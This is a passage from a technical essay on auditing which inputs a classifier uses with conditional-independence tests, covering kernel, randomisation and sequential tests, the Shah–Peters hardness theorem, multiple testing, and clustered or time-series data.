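The covariance is zero only if w₁ = −w₂. Random weights almost never satisfy this, but training with the penalty moves the weights towards it. If the noise helps to predict repayment, the ordinary loss keeps w₂ away from zero, so w₁ also stays away from zero. The model's output becomes independent of the protected attribute because the model uses the attribute to cancel the part of X₂ that reflects it.

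Reimers and colleagues write that independence "obviously ensures" that the classifier does not use the variable. This example is a counterexample, and so is the exactly-one rule, which satisfies demographic parity for every column in the table while using two of them. They are right that independence is also too strict, as we saw with home ownership in the original loan model. They propose requiring independence given the label instead, and prove that an ideal classifier satisfies this condition in a linear version of their setting. But if repayment depends only on the noise, the weights w₁ = −w₂ also satisfy the condition, so it does not rule out cancellation.

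A defender of faithfulness can reply that training achieves only approximate independence, because the penalty competes with the classification loss and the training program estimates the penalty from small batches of data. Reimers and colleagues mention an age classifier for which debiasing significantly reduced gender bias but also lowered accuracy on an unbiased test set from 0.789 to 0.781. Some dependence probably remains after such training, so the distribution may still be faithful.

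This reply saves the assumption but does not help an auditor who has few records. If the remaining correlation is 0.01, a test with 1,000 records will usually miss it. Data from another population may reveal more, because the cancellation depends on how the inputs are related. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, if X₂ rose by 0.8 for each unit of X₁ in another region, the covariance between X₁ and the score would be 0.2 times the variance of X₁. The auditor can also test whether the score depends on the protected attribute given all the other inputs. With X₂ held fixed, the score rises by one for each unit of X₁, so the test can detect the dependence unless the other inputs determine the attribute.

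## What conditional-independence tests can and cannot show

The proofs for the search algorithms assume that every finding of dependence or independence is correct. In practice, these findings come from statistical tests on a limited number of records. The null hypothesis is that an input X and the prediction Ŷ are independent given a set Z of other inputs. The test computes a statistic that tends to be large when this hypothesis is false. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true, and the test rejects the hypothesis when the p-value is below a chosen level, often 5%. A test is valid if its probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis is at most the chosen level. Its power is the probability that it rejects a false one.

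Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, consider the assumption that tests give correct results to be the most fragile of the standard assumptions in practice. In Grow-Shrink, a false positive in the growing phase enlarges the conditioning set for later tests, and a missed dependence can keep an input the classifier uses out of the result.

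### Tables, correlations and residuals

For variables with few values, the usual test compares the observed number of records with the number expected under independence, within each group of records that share the same value of Z. The chi-squared statistic sums (observed − expected)² / expected over all cells. Of the 500 home owners in the loan data, 225 got a loan, but the expected number under independence is 125. The statistic is 213, far above the 5% cut-off of 3.84. Within each income group, the observed and expected counts are equal, so the statistic given income is 0.

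This test assumes little about the form of the relationship, but it needs enough records in every group. Exact predictions can also leave a group with only one outcome. Here, the classifier refuses every low-income applicant, so that group carries no information about home ownership. The standard formula still counts a degree of freedom for it, which raises the cut-off from 3.84 to 5.99 and reduces the test's power.

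For continuous variables, the classic choice is partial correlation. The analyst predicts X from Z and Ŷ from Z by linear regression, then correlates the two sets of residuals, the parts that Z does not explain. With n records, k conditioning variables and a sample partial correlation r, Fisher's Z test compares

√(n − k − 3) · |arctanh(r)|

with a standard normal distribution. Conditioning is cheap here, because it does not split the records into groups. With 1,000 records, going from no conditioning variables to 20 lowers the square root only from 31.6 to 31.3. The price is a strong assumption. Zero partial correlation is equivalent to conditional independence if the variables are jointly normal, but not in general.

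*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) gives a simple case where the test is invalid. Let X = Z·N₁ and Y = Z·N₂, where Z, N₁ and N₂ are independent standard normal variables. X and Y are independent given Z, but both vary more when Z is far from zero. The product XY has a variance of 3, while the test assumes 1, so in large samples the test at the 5% level wrongly rejects conditional independence about 26% of the time.

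Their own test, the generalised covariance measure (GCM), corrects this and allows any regression method. If m(z) and g(z) are the estimated averages of X and Ŷ given Z = z, it computes for each record

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − m(zᵢ)) · (ŷᵢ − g(zᵢ)),

and divides the mean of these products by its standard error. The main condition for validity is that the mean squared errors of the two regressions, multiplied together, shrink faster than 1/n. Neither regression has to be very accurate by itself.

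The GCM can detect a dependence only if the conditional covariance does not average to zero over Z. Under the rule that approves applicants with exactly one of a high income and a clean record, a high income leads to approval for applicants with a recent default and to rejection for those with a clean record. The covariance between income and the decision is 0.25 in the first group and −0.25 in the second. These average to zero, so the GCM has no power to detect that the decision depends on income given the credit record.

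### Kernel tests and RCoT

He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, give a characterisation that shows what the GCM leaves out. X and Ŷ are independent given Z if and only if

E[w(Z) · (a(X) − E[a(X) | Z]) · (b(Ŷ) − E[b(Ŷ) | Z])] = 0

for all functions a, b and w with finite variance. The GCM checks one choice, with a(X) = X, b(Ŷ) = Ŷ and w = 1. The kernel conditional independence test (KCI) checks a very large class of smooth functions at once, using a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two records are. It assumes no particular form of relationship, but it does assume that the averages given Z are smooth enough to estimate.

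KCI compares every record with every other, and its running time grows with the cube of the sample size. Strobl, Visweswaran and Zhang (2017), in *Approximate Kernel-based Conditional Independence Tests for Fast Non-Parametric Causal Discovery*, introduced two faster approximations, RCIT and RCoT. With their settings, RCoT works as follows:

1. Transform X and Ŷ with five random cosine waves each, and Z with 25.
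2. Use ridge regression, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients, to remove from the X and Ŷ waves whatever the Z waves predict.
3. Compute the 25 covariances between the remaining parts, add up their squares and multiply by n.
4. Compare the result with its approximate distribution under the null hypothesis, a weighted sum of chi-squared variables.

In simulations by Strobl and colleagues, KCI ran out of memory at 5,000 records, while RCIT and RCoT handled a million in just over six seconds. With ten conditioning variables, RCoT had the most accurate p-values of the three tests and KCI the least. The researchers recommend RCoT for conditioning sets of four or more variables, and later audits of image classifiers have used it.

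RCIT combines X with Z before the first step, but RCoT does not. Like the GCM, RCoT therefore misses dependences that average out over Z. Strobl and colleagues call such distributions "rather contrived" and expect them to be rare. The balanced exactly-one rule is an example, so an auditor who suspects interactions between inputs has a reason to prefer RCIT.

Running these tests also involves choosing software and settings. *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* (2024) lists seven settings that affect RCoT, including the numbers of waves and the strength of the ridge penalty. *Fourier Feature Methods for Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that the version of RCIT in causal-learn, a popular Python library, does not directly support discrete variables, such as a yes/no decision.

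### The theorem of Shah and Peters

Each of these tests assumes something about how X and Ŷ vary with Z. Shah and Peters prove that some such assumption is unavoidable when Z is continuous. Their theorem covers distributions of (X, Ŷ, Z) that have a density and whose variables are bounded in size by M, which may be infinite. Suppose a test on n samples rejects with probability at most α under every such distribution in which X and Ŷ are independent given Z. Then it also rejects with probability at most α under every such distribution in which they are dependent given Z. This holds for any n, any M, and any α between 0 and 1.

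At the 5% level, a test that is valid for every null distribution therefore has at most 5% power against any dependence. An auditor could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting at random one time in 20. Any test with more power must reject some true null hypotheses more than 5% of the time. Collecting more records does not help, because the theorem holds for every sample size.

The proof works by encoding X in the digits of Z. Suppose a lender stores income as 52,300.00001 for a home owner and 52,300.00000 for a tenant. Income now determines home ownership, so home ownership adds no information once income is known, and the null hypothesis is true. But the records are almost identical to those of a second lender, who stores round incomes and whose model does use home ownership. A test that usually rejects the null hypothesis for the second lender will usually also reject it, mistakenly,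 for the first.

For the general case, Shah and Peters truncate the binary expansions of the variables after many digits, append the digits of X to those of Z, and add a little noise so that the distribution still has a density. The proof is hard because a test may reject on a very intricate set of possible samples. They approximate this set by a finite number of boxes and show that at least one of many ways of hiding the digits gives a null distribution that the test rejects nearly as often as the dependent one. Some dependent distributions differ from every null distribution by at least 1/24 in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. But mixtures of null distributions, each with X hidden differently, can come arbitrarily close to them.

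The theorem also covers a discrete X and a discrete prediction, but Z must be continuous. If Z has only a few values, the analyst can run an ordinary independence test on the cases that share each value of Z and combine the results. The theorem therefore does not apply to the loan example, where every input is yes or no.

The difficulty remains even if the auditor knows that the prediction is an exact function of the inputs. If Z includes an exact continuous measurement, no two records have the same Z, so the auditor cannot find two that match on Z but have different predictions, which would show that the prediction depends on more than Z. Some function of Z alone, however jagged, therefore fits every prediction in the table. The auditor can exclude that function only by assuming something about the model, such as smoothness, or by getting more information about it.

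### Regression errors in practice

Few real datasets encode one variable in the distant digits of another, so He and colleagues looked for the causes of failures in practice and traced them to errors in estimating the averages of X and Ŷ given Z. They prove that if these averages were known exactly, a kernel test could be valid at every sample size and would detect any fixed dependence as the data grew.

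When both regressions have errors that follow the same pattern in Z, the residuals are correlated even if X and Ŷ are independent given Z. In one simulation, the false positive rate was 21% when the dependence to be detected involved the same components of Z as the regressions, and 10% when it involved different ones. The paper's usual significance level is 5%. Adding test records can raise the false positive rate further. If the regressions stay fixed, the bias in the KCI statistic remains while the cut-off shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the test eventually rejects almost every true null hypothesis.

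He and colleagues also found a conflict between power and validity. A test can detect a dependence that changes sign as Z changes only if its kernel compares records with nearby values of Z. They suggest choosing the kernel that gives the most power on separate data. With regressions trained on 200 records, this tended to favour kernels that picked up regression errors. With 1,000 training records, the false positive rate stayed near its target for all the kernel widths they tried.

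A conditional-independence test can fail even when it uses the right type of model. In *Conditional independence testing under misspecified inductive biases*, Maia Polo, Sun and Banerjee (2023) generated 250 training records with 500 conditioning variables. X depended linearly on five of the variables and Y on five others, so linear regression was correct for both. They ran the GCM at the 10% level over 100 training sets. Minimum-norm least squares made the test invalid most of the time, while the LASSO, which favours solutions with few variables, gave a false positive rate much closer to 10%.

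They also analyse a test that compares two predictors of the target, one with access to X and one without. It rejects conditional independence if the first has a significantly lower error. A poor second predictor causes false positives, and a poor first predictor reduces power. The false positives are a problem in an audit because the lender's model could itself serve as the first predictor, and it would make no errors in predicting its own decisions. Any mistake by the second predictor would then count as evidence for X. With 1,000 test records, a loss of 1 per wrong decision and no added noise, three mistakes are enough to reject at the 5% level. An input that the model never uses would seem important merely because the auditor's second predictor was 99% accurate.

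Another response is to test only whether X changes the average of the target given Z, as Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) do in *Testing Conditional Mean Independence Using Generative Neural Networks*. For noisy labels, the hypothesis that X does not change this average is weaker than conditional independence. For a yes/no prediction the two are equivalent, because the average determines both probabilities. They are also equivalent for an exact score if X and Z together contain all the model's inputs. None of the ten earlier tests of this kind that Zhang and colleagues compared combined good performance with many variables, a general guarantee on false positives and the ability to detect effects as small as their own test can.

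### Conditional randomisation

The conditional randomisation test, which Emmanuel Candès and colleagues proposed in 2018, avoids modelling how the target depends on the inputs. It requires the distribution of the tested input given the others:

1. Compute a statistic on the real records, such as the number of home owners among approved applicants.
2. Replace the tested input in every record with a new value drawn from its distribution given that record's other inputs. Leave everything else, including the prediction, unchanged.
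3. Recompute the statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times. The p-value is (1 + the number of redraws with a statistic at least as large as the real one) / (K + 1).

If the input is independent of the prediction given the other inputs, the real column is another draw from the same distribution as the simulated columns, so its statistic should not stand out from theirs. This holds for any statistic and any sample size.

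In the loan data, all 250 approved applicants have a high income, and 225 of them own a home. To test home ownership, the auditor can redraw it from income, which gives each approved applicant a home with probability 0.9. The redrawn counts of approved homeowners average 225 with a standard deviation of 4.7, so the p-value is about 0.5. To test income, the auditor can redraw it from home ownership and count the approved applicants with a high income. Redraws give about 205, compared with 250 in the data, so with 99 redraws the p-value is almost certainly 1/100, the lowest possible. Redrawing the first bureau's record (B) from its copy (D) returns the original column every time, so the p-value is 1 even though the model uses B.

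The auditor usually has to estimate the distribution for step 2, so the risk of error moves from the model of the prediction to the model of the inputs. Suppose the auditor estimates that 85% of high-income applicants own homes, but the true figure is 90%. The redrawn counts then average 212.5, with a standard deviation of 5.6. The real count of 225 has a p-value below 0.02, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the decision depends on home ownership. With ten times as many records and the same mistake, the real count would be seven standard deviations above the average.

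Modeling the inputs instead of the prediction is still worthwhile if the inputs are easier to model, or if the auditor has many more input records than predictions. This approach is not an exception to the theorem of Shah and Peters, because knowing the distribution of the tested input restricts the null hypothesis.

*The Holdout Randomization Test* (Tansey, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) makes the procedure fast enough for machine learning. Many statistics, such as a regression coefficient, require refitting a model after every redraw. The holdout randomisation test trains one predictor on part of the data and uses its error on the remaining records as the statistic, so each redraw requires only new predictions. The p-value is calculated from the number of redraws with an error no higher than the original, because a useful input should lower the error. A bad predictor reduces the test's power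 but does not make it invalid.

To protect against a wrong model of the inputs, Tansey and colleagues fit that model to many random resamples of the data and weight each redraw so that uncertainty about the model counts against a discovery. They designed the test for labels, so an auditor must replace the label with the classifier's prediction. If the auditor can also run the classifier and use it as the predictor, an unused input always gets a p-value of 1, because redrawing that input doesn't change the classifier's output. Its conditional predictive impact is exactly zero for the same reason.

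### Tests for trained models

In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) adapt randomisation to explain single predictions. They argue that plain conditional independence is the wrong null hypothesis for a neural network, since the output usually changes at least slightly with every input. They instead test whether the output for a given case is surprisingly high compared with the output after replacing a feature, or a group of features, with a plausible alternative.

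Their first method, the interpretability randomisation test (IRT), draws many replacements for each feature and computes a p-value as above. The second, the one-shot feature test (OSFT), draws only one and records how far the output falls. If a feature is unimportant, a fall and a rise of the same size are equally likely. The number of large rises therefore estimates how many of the large falls are due to chance. The OSFT selects all falls of at least z*, where z* satisfies

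(1 + number of rises of at least z*) / (number of falls of at least z*) ≤ α.

With α = 0.2, for example, 40 large falls and seven large rises are acceptable, because (7 + 1)/40 = 0.2. The aim is to control the false discovery rate, the average share of selected features that are selected wrongly.

Burns and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data where they knew the right answers. Each feature came from an "interesting" distribution with probability 0.3 and from an ordinary one otherwise. One model was a network trained to add up the absolute values of 25 features. The other took 100 features in pairs, and a pair counted only if both values were large. With a target false discovery rate of 20%, the results for one-sided tests were as follows.

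| Features | Model | IRT: false discoveries | IRT: important features found | OSFT: false discoveries | OSFT: important features found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | pairs | 0.2% | 39.3% | 0.6% | 83.6% |
| Independent | network | 13.9% | 97.9% | 21.2% | 96.2% |
| Correlated | pairs | 0% | 0% | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| Correlated | network | 12.9% | 71.6% | 14.2% | 61.1% |

False discoveries stayed below or close to the target, but with correlated features both methods missed almost all the important features in the paired model. The network uses all 25 features in every case, but a feature counts as important only when its value comes from the interesting distribution, so the selected features are not a list of the inputs the model uses.

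For Inception v3, an image classifier, the OSFT selected 72 of 222 hand-drawn patches in 50 photographs at a target of 20%. For a language model that rates film reviews, it selected about 4% of 95,518 words at a target of 15%.

The theorem behind the OSFT does not guarantee these targets, because it holds only when the changes in output are independent across features. For independent cases with at most N features each, Burns and colleagues prove only that the false discovery rate is at most Nα. The photographs had 4.4 hand-drawn patches on average, so at least one had five or more, and the bound is at least 5 × 0.2 = 1. The reviews averaged 96 words, which gives a bound above 14. Since a rate cannot exceed 1, these bounds guarantee nothing, and the evidence that the method works in these two applications comes from the simulations.

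Poor replacements cause false selections too. In a photograph of an airship, replacing the airship lowered the model's probability for the correct class from 0.97 to 0.05. Replacing an arbitrary patch of sky lowered it to 0.81, and the OSFT selected that patch as well. The program that filled in the sky produced an unrealistic image. Moving the automatically chosen patches by one pixel also changed the results, and the selections overlapped by 75% on average.

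### Sequential tests

An auditor who gets a p-value of 0.06 may want to collect more records and test again, but repeating an ordinary test until it rejects raises the false positive rate above the test's level. With a sequential test, the auditor can check the evidence after every record. The auditor multiplies together e-values as records arrive. Each e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. The probability that the product ever reaches 20 under the null hypothesis is at most 1/20, so rejecting when it does gives a 5% level.

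Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models*, study e-values that combine betting with conditional randomisation. One of them is

1 + λ · (loss with the redrawn input − loss with the real input),

where λ is the size of the bet. Suppose the auditor can run the loan model and scores each wrong decision as a loss of 1. The real inputs always reproduce the recorded decision. Redrawing income changes 9% of decisions, and with λ = 1 each change doubles the product. Five changes bring it to 32, which takes about 56 applicants on average. With a less accurate predictor λ should be smaller, because a single lost bet at λ = 1 reduces the product to zero for good.

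Let Δ be the average increase in loss and σ the standard deviation of the loss. For small effects, with the best λ, the logarithm of the product grows by about Δ²/(2σ²) per record. Reaching 20 takes about 6(σ/Δ)² records, which is 600 if Δ is a tenth of σ and 60,000 if it is a hundredth. Reyero-Lobo and colleagues also compare this e-value with one that is optimal if the analyst knows the target's distribution given all the inputs. When the analyst has to approximate that distribution, either e-value can be more powerful.

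Sequential tests of this type depend on the model of the inputs as much as ordinary randomisation tests do. Reyero-Lobo and colleagues derive tighter limits on the extra false positives that an estimated model can cause. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) compares several sequential tests on benchmarks from He and colleagues. All of them controlled false positives when given the true conditional distribution. When they had to learn it, the paper's kernel test did reasonably well, but the others had too many false positives, low power or both.

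### A thousand irrelevant inputs

Even valid tests produce many false positives when an auditor runs many of them. If an auditor tests 1,000 irrelevant inputs at the 5% level, about 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 will appear to matter. Suppose the auditor also tests 20 inputs that the model does use, and each test has 80% power. The auditor would then report about 66 inputs, and about 50 of them (76%) would be false positives.

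The Bonferroni correction is the simplest remedy. It divides the significance level α by the number of tests, so with 1,020 inputs and α = 0.05, each p-value must be below about 0.00005. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5% but misses many weak effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Burns and colleagues use for the IRT, controls the false discovery rate instead. It sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and reports those k inputs. This works if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version works however the tests are related, but for 1,020 tests its cut-offs are about 7.5 times stricter.

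Corrections for multiple testing also affect how many redraws a randomisation test needs. With 99 redraws, no p-value can be below 0.01. For 1,020 inputs and α = 0.05, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would then select either no inputs or at least 204. To report just the 20 used inputs, the auditor would need at least 1,019 redraws for each test.

Neither correction automatically covers a search such as Grow-Shrink, where the choice of each test depends on earlier results. Every correction also lowers power, which makes an audit more likely to miss an input.

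### What a non-significant result means

A model may depend on an input even when the test gives a p-value above 0.05. The input may have a copy in the dataset, its effect may cancel out in the quantity the test measures, or it may matter only for rare applicants. Most often, the test has too few records. A power calculation gives the probability that the test would detect an effect of a given size. The table below lists this probability for Fisher's Z test at the 5% level with 20 conditioning inputs, assuming normal variables.

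| True partial correlation | Power with 1,000 records | Records needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | nearly 100% | 105 |
| 0.1 | 88% | about 800 |
| 0.05 | 35% | about 3,200 |
| 0.01 | 6% | about 78,500 |

With 1,000 records, a non-significant result is good evidence against a partial correlation of 0.3 and almost no evidence against one of 0.01. Before looking at the result, the auditor should decide what effect size would matter to the people affected.

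To use an equivalence bound, the auditor sets a limit below which an effect is negligible and checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within it. If the estimated partial correlation is 0.01 with 1,000 records and 20 conditioning inputs, the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.07. The auditor can rule out a correlation of 0.1 but not one of 0.05. A theorem by Shah and Peters gives a similar interval for the average covariance in the GCM if the regressions are accurate enough and are fitted on separate data. Even when the interval is narrow and around zero, there can be large effects that cancel out across groups, as in the exactly-one rule.

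Exact predictions allow a bound without this gap. The auditor fits a rule that uses only the proposed blanket and compares its predictions with the model's on new records. If the two agree on all n randomly sampled records, then with 95% confidence they disagree for at most about 3/n of the population, or 0.3% when n is 1,000. The model may still use other inputs, but within this population they can make its prediction differ from the rule's for at most that share of applicants. This bound and the power calculations assume that the records are independent, so 1,000 records from 200 applicants would support much weaker conclusions.

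## Samples that are not independent of one another

The tests described so far assume that records are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Records are independent if knowing one gives no information about another, and identically distributed if they all come from the same probability distribution. The tests rely on this assumption to calculate the standard error. The average of n independent values, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. If the values are positively correlated, their average varies more than this, and a test that uses the formula rejects true null hypotheses too often.

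Data for auditing classifiers often violate the assumption:

- A hospital takes several images of one patient, and they all show the same body.
- Each frame of a video closely resembles the frame before it.
- The tokens (words or parts of words) in one text share an author and a subject.
- Linked nodes in a graph, such as friends in a social network, tend to be alike.
- Data pooled from several hospitals combine different patients and equipment.

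Images of one patient, frames of one video, tokens in one text and linked nodes in a graph are dependent on one another. This dependence makes chance patterns look significant. Pooled hospital data have a different problem because the distribution changes from group to group, which can happen even if every patient appears only once. These differences create real patterns in the pooled data that may have nothing to do with the classifier.

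### A thousand images from 100 patients

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 images, ten from each of 100 patients, and a classifier's score for each image. One feature in the table is the type of scanner, which is the same for all of a patient's images. The classifier does not use this feature, and the feature is unrelated to the patients' conditions. The scores of two images of the same patient have a correlation of 0.5 because the images look alike.

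Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give an approximate factor by which the true variance of an estimated effect exceeds the usual estimate:

1 + ρₓ · ρᵤ · (m − 1).

Here m is the number of images per patient, ρₓ is the within-patient correlation of the feature, and ρᵤ is the within-patient correlation of the part of the score that the test leaves unexplained. The formula is exact when every patient has the same number of images and the feature is constant within each patient. For the scanner, ρₓ = 1 and the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 1,000 images therefore have an effective sample size of about 1,000/5.5 ≈ 182 independent images.

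The test statistic should have a standard deviation of 1, but here it is √5.5, or about 2.35. The usual 5% cut-off of 1.96 is then only 0.84 standard deviations from zero, so the test rejects a true null hypothesis about 40% of the time. Taking more images of the same patients raises this rate further.

| Images per patient | Total images | Variance factor | Effective sample size | False positive rate of a 5% test |
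|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 1.5 | 133 | 11% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 5.5 | 182 | 40% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 50.5 | 198 | 78% |

The effective sample size stays below 100/0.5 = 200, however many images the auditor adds. It can shrink just as much in real data. *Are arch width measurements from Invisalign arch width tables reliable?* reports 840 dental measurements from 35 patients that were worth about 72 to 88 independent ones. Weak correlation can also cause trouble when groups are large. Cameron and Miller describe an earnings study of 18,946 people in 49 US states, where a within-state correlation of 0.032 made the correct standard errors of state-level variables 3.7 times the usual ones.

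The risk of a false positive depends on the feature. If a feature varies as much among one patient's images as it does between patients, ρₓ = 0 and the formula gives no inflation. A feature with ρₓ = 0.3, such as a rough measure of lesion symmetry, would have a false positive rate of about 20% in the example.

### False inputs in the blanket

Suppose the table has 50 features like scanner type, all constant within a patient and unrelated to the scores. If the auditor tested each one separately at the 5% level, about 20 would appear to matter, compared with two or three if the images were independent. The Bonferroni correction would still leave about eight, because it lowers the threshold without correcting the standard error. Grow-Shrink would add the first of these features to pass its test. The shrinking phase would often keep that feature, because it uses the same images and the same incorrect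 standard error.

Conditioning on the right inputs reduces the problem. If the test conditioned on all the classifier's inputs and modelled the function perfectly, it would leave nothing unexplained, so there would be no correlation to inflate the variance. But the conditioning set is incomplete early in a search, and an auditor who describes images with a few named features never has the full input. If those features lowered ρᵤ from 0.5 to 0.2, the false positive rate for scanner type would still be about 24%.

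### Series and networks

In a video, the correlation between two frames usually falls as the time between them grows. *Gaussian Processes for Independence Tests with Non-iid Data in Causal Inference* (Flaxman, Neill and Smola, 2015) reports a simulation of pairs of independent series. In one series, each value was 0.9 times the previous value plus noise, and in the other the multiplier was 0.8. With 100 time points, only 60% of the correlations between the two were within ±0.2, compared with 95% for series of pure noise. By a standard approximation, the variance of the sample correlation is multiplied by (1 + 0.9 × 0.8)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 6.1, so 100 frames with this dependence would estimate a correlation about as precisely as 16 independent ones.

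*Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference (2019)* shows that two independent variables can appear associated in data from a social network if each is similar among connected people. The paper distinguishes this from confounding, in which a common cause produces a real association. Adjusting for common causes therefore does not remove the spurious association.

### Patterns that exist only in pooled data

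Differences between hospitals can mislead an auditor even when every image is independent. Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of images. The first takes 90% of its images with a portable scanner, and the classifier flags 80% of all its images because its patients are very ill. The second takes 10% of its images with a portable scanner, and the classifier flags 20% of all its images. Within each hospital, scanner type and prediction are independent, but in the pooled data the classifier flags 74% of images from portable scanners and 26% of the others.

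Correcting the standard error does not help here, because the gap is real and a larger sample only makes it more certain. The auditor has to compare images within each hospital, or condition on the inputs that account for the difference.

Groups can also differ in how strongly a feature affects the outcome. Using simulations, Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015) found in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* that ignoring this variation can raise the false positive rate of a 5% test to between 20% and 50%. A false positive here means rejecting the null hypothesis when the average effect is zero. In an audit, some of these rejections would be correct, because a classifier can use a feature whose effects average to zero across groups.

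### Treating the patient as the unit

The simplest remedy for dependence is to keep one image per patient. This assumes only that the patients are independent, but it discards 900 of the 1,000 images. Averaging each patient's scores keeps more information. For scanner type, the 100 averages carry as much information as the full 182 independent images, but averaging hides features that vary between images of the same patient. Aarts and colleagues prefer a multilevel model, which uses all the data by estimating the variation within and between groups separately, but the auditor has to specify the model correctly.

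Another option is to keep every image and correct the standard error. For the generalised covariance measure, the auditor can add up the residual products for each patient g to get a total S_g, then use

Σ S_g / √(Σ S_g²)

as the test statistic. This allows any pattern of correlation within a patient, but it needs accurate regressions and many patients. Cameron and Miller warn that cluster-robust tests reject too often when there are few groups, and that "few" can mean anything from under 20 to under 50. A study of 10,000 images from six hospitals would have too few groups if images from the same hospital were dependent.

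Permutation tests can also keep groups intact. The auditor repeatedly shuffles scanner types among patients, giving all ten images of a patient the same type, and recomputes the statistic after each shuffle. This assumes the patients are exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis any assignment of scanners to patients was equally likely. Flaxman and colleagues point out that shuffling for a conditional test must preserve each variable's relationship with the conditioning set. The auditor can therefore swap scanners only between patients who match on that set, or nearly match if it is continuous. Having few groups is again a problem. If two of five hospitals used a new scanner, there would be only ten ways to assign it, so no p-value could be below 0.1.

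The conditional randomisation test needs the same change. Redrawing scanner type separately for each image would assign several scanner types to one patient, and the test would again reject a true null hypothesis about 40% of the time. Redrawing it once per patient fixes this. The test is then valid however the scores are related, provided the auditor knows how patients were assigned to scanners.

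None of these methods works if the data do not record which images belong to which patient. *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum‐Aided Vision Enhancer* lacked this information and treated every image as a separate observation. *Resource allocation under uncertainty and equity constraints in Parkinson’s disease care* also lacked patient identifiers, but it calculated how strong the within-patient correlation, ρ, would have to be for each result to lose significance. Suppose a scanner effect is three standard errors from zero and the auditor believes there are about ten images per patient. The effect loses significance at the 5% level once 1 + 9ρ exceeds (3/1.96)², which happens when ρ is about 0.15. Within-patient correlations are often higher than that, so the finding would be weak.

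### Shifts, blocks and wild bootstraps

A single long video has no separate groups to shuffle. Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, explain that shuffling individual frames destroys the similarity between neighbouring frames and so produces too many false positives. One alternative is to shift one series relative to the other, wrapping the end round to the beginning. This keeps the order within each series but breaks the link between them. It works only for testing independence, and in 2014 it was still an open question whether it reliably detects dependence as the data grow.

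A block bootstrap resamples blocks of consecutive frames to estimate how much a statistic varies. It assumes that frames in different blocks are almost independent, so the blocks must be long, but there must also be many of them. A video of 1,000 frames has only 20 blocks of 50 frames.

The wild bootstrap that Chwialkowski and colleagues study leaves the data in order and multiplies the terms of the test statistic by a random series. Neighbouring values of this series are similar, so the simulated statistics reflect the dependence between neighbouring frames. One such series is

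Wₜ = e^(−1/l) · Wₜ₋₁ + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) · εₜ,

where εₜ is independent standard normal noise and l controls how quickly the similarity fades. They prove that the false positive rate approaches the chosen level and that the test eventually detects any fixed dependence. The proof requires a stationary series, whose statistical properties do not change over time, and dependence that fades quickly enough. A video that cuts between scenes may not qualify. They apply the method to comparing two distributions and to testing plain independence, not conditional independence.

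### Removing the shared structure by regression

Flaxman and colleagues propose a conditional test for data with known positions in time, in space or on a network. It has three steps:

1. Predict each variable from its position with a Gaussian process, a flexible regression method that assumes nearby points have similar values. Keep the residuals.
2. Predict the residuals of the input and the target from those of the conditioning set, and again keep what is left.
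3. Test whether the two remaining series are independent.

They demonstrate the first step on two unrelated series that happened to have a correlation of 0.61. A kernel test that assumed independent records gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. After the regression, the correlation was 0.01 and the p-value 0.40.

The method assumes that the regressions are accurate and that each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. A yes/no prediction has a variance that changes with its average, so its noise cannot be independent unless position determines the prediction completely or has no effect on it. An auditor should therefore use the classifier's score instead, if it is available. The proof also assumes faithfulness, so it does not cover effects that cancel out. The regression can also remove evidence. If a lesion grows steadily during a video and the classifier responds to its size,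 removing the trend from both series leaves only small fluctuations to test.

### Recent tests for time series

Wieck-Sosa, Haddad and Ramdas (2025), in *The Dynamic Generalized Covariance Measure for Conditional Independence Testing*, extend the generalised covariance measure to a single series whose behaviour changes over time. Their test keeps a running sum of the residual products from the start of the series and records the largest absolute value it reaches. It compares this value with those from simulated normal noise whose variance changes in the same way. The test can therefore detect a dependence that appears in only part of a video. It requires that the regressions track the changes over time accurately and that the dependence between points fades as they get further apart. Like the original measure, it misses dependences that average out over the conditioning set. *Testing Conditional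 Independence via Density Ratio Regression* (2025) presents a test that can detect every kind of conditional dependence, given enough data, when the dependence between records is weak.

For models with memory, *Conditional Independence Testing in Time Series* (Shi and Shah, 2026) tests whether an input's history adds information about the next output once the histories of the output and the other variables are known. Shi and Shah fit the regressions on the whole series because splitting it does not produce independent halves. This requires assuming that dependence fades quickly and that deleting a short block barely changes the fitted regressions. They simulated 2,500 time points in which the input had no effect on the output, but both depended on the output's past in the same nonlinear way. Their tests wrongly rejected independence close to 5% of the time, as intended. Three standard linear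 tests and a weighted generalised covariance measure that used a less flexible regression rejected it far too often.

### Adding a label for the source

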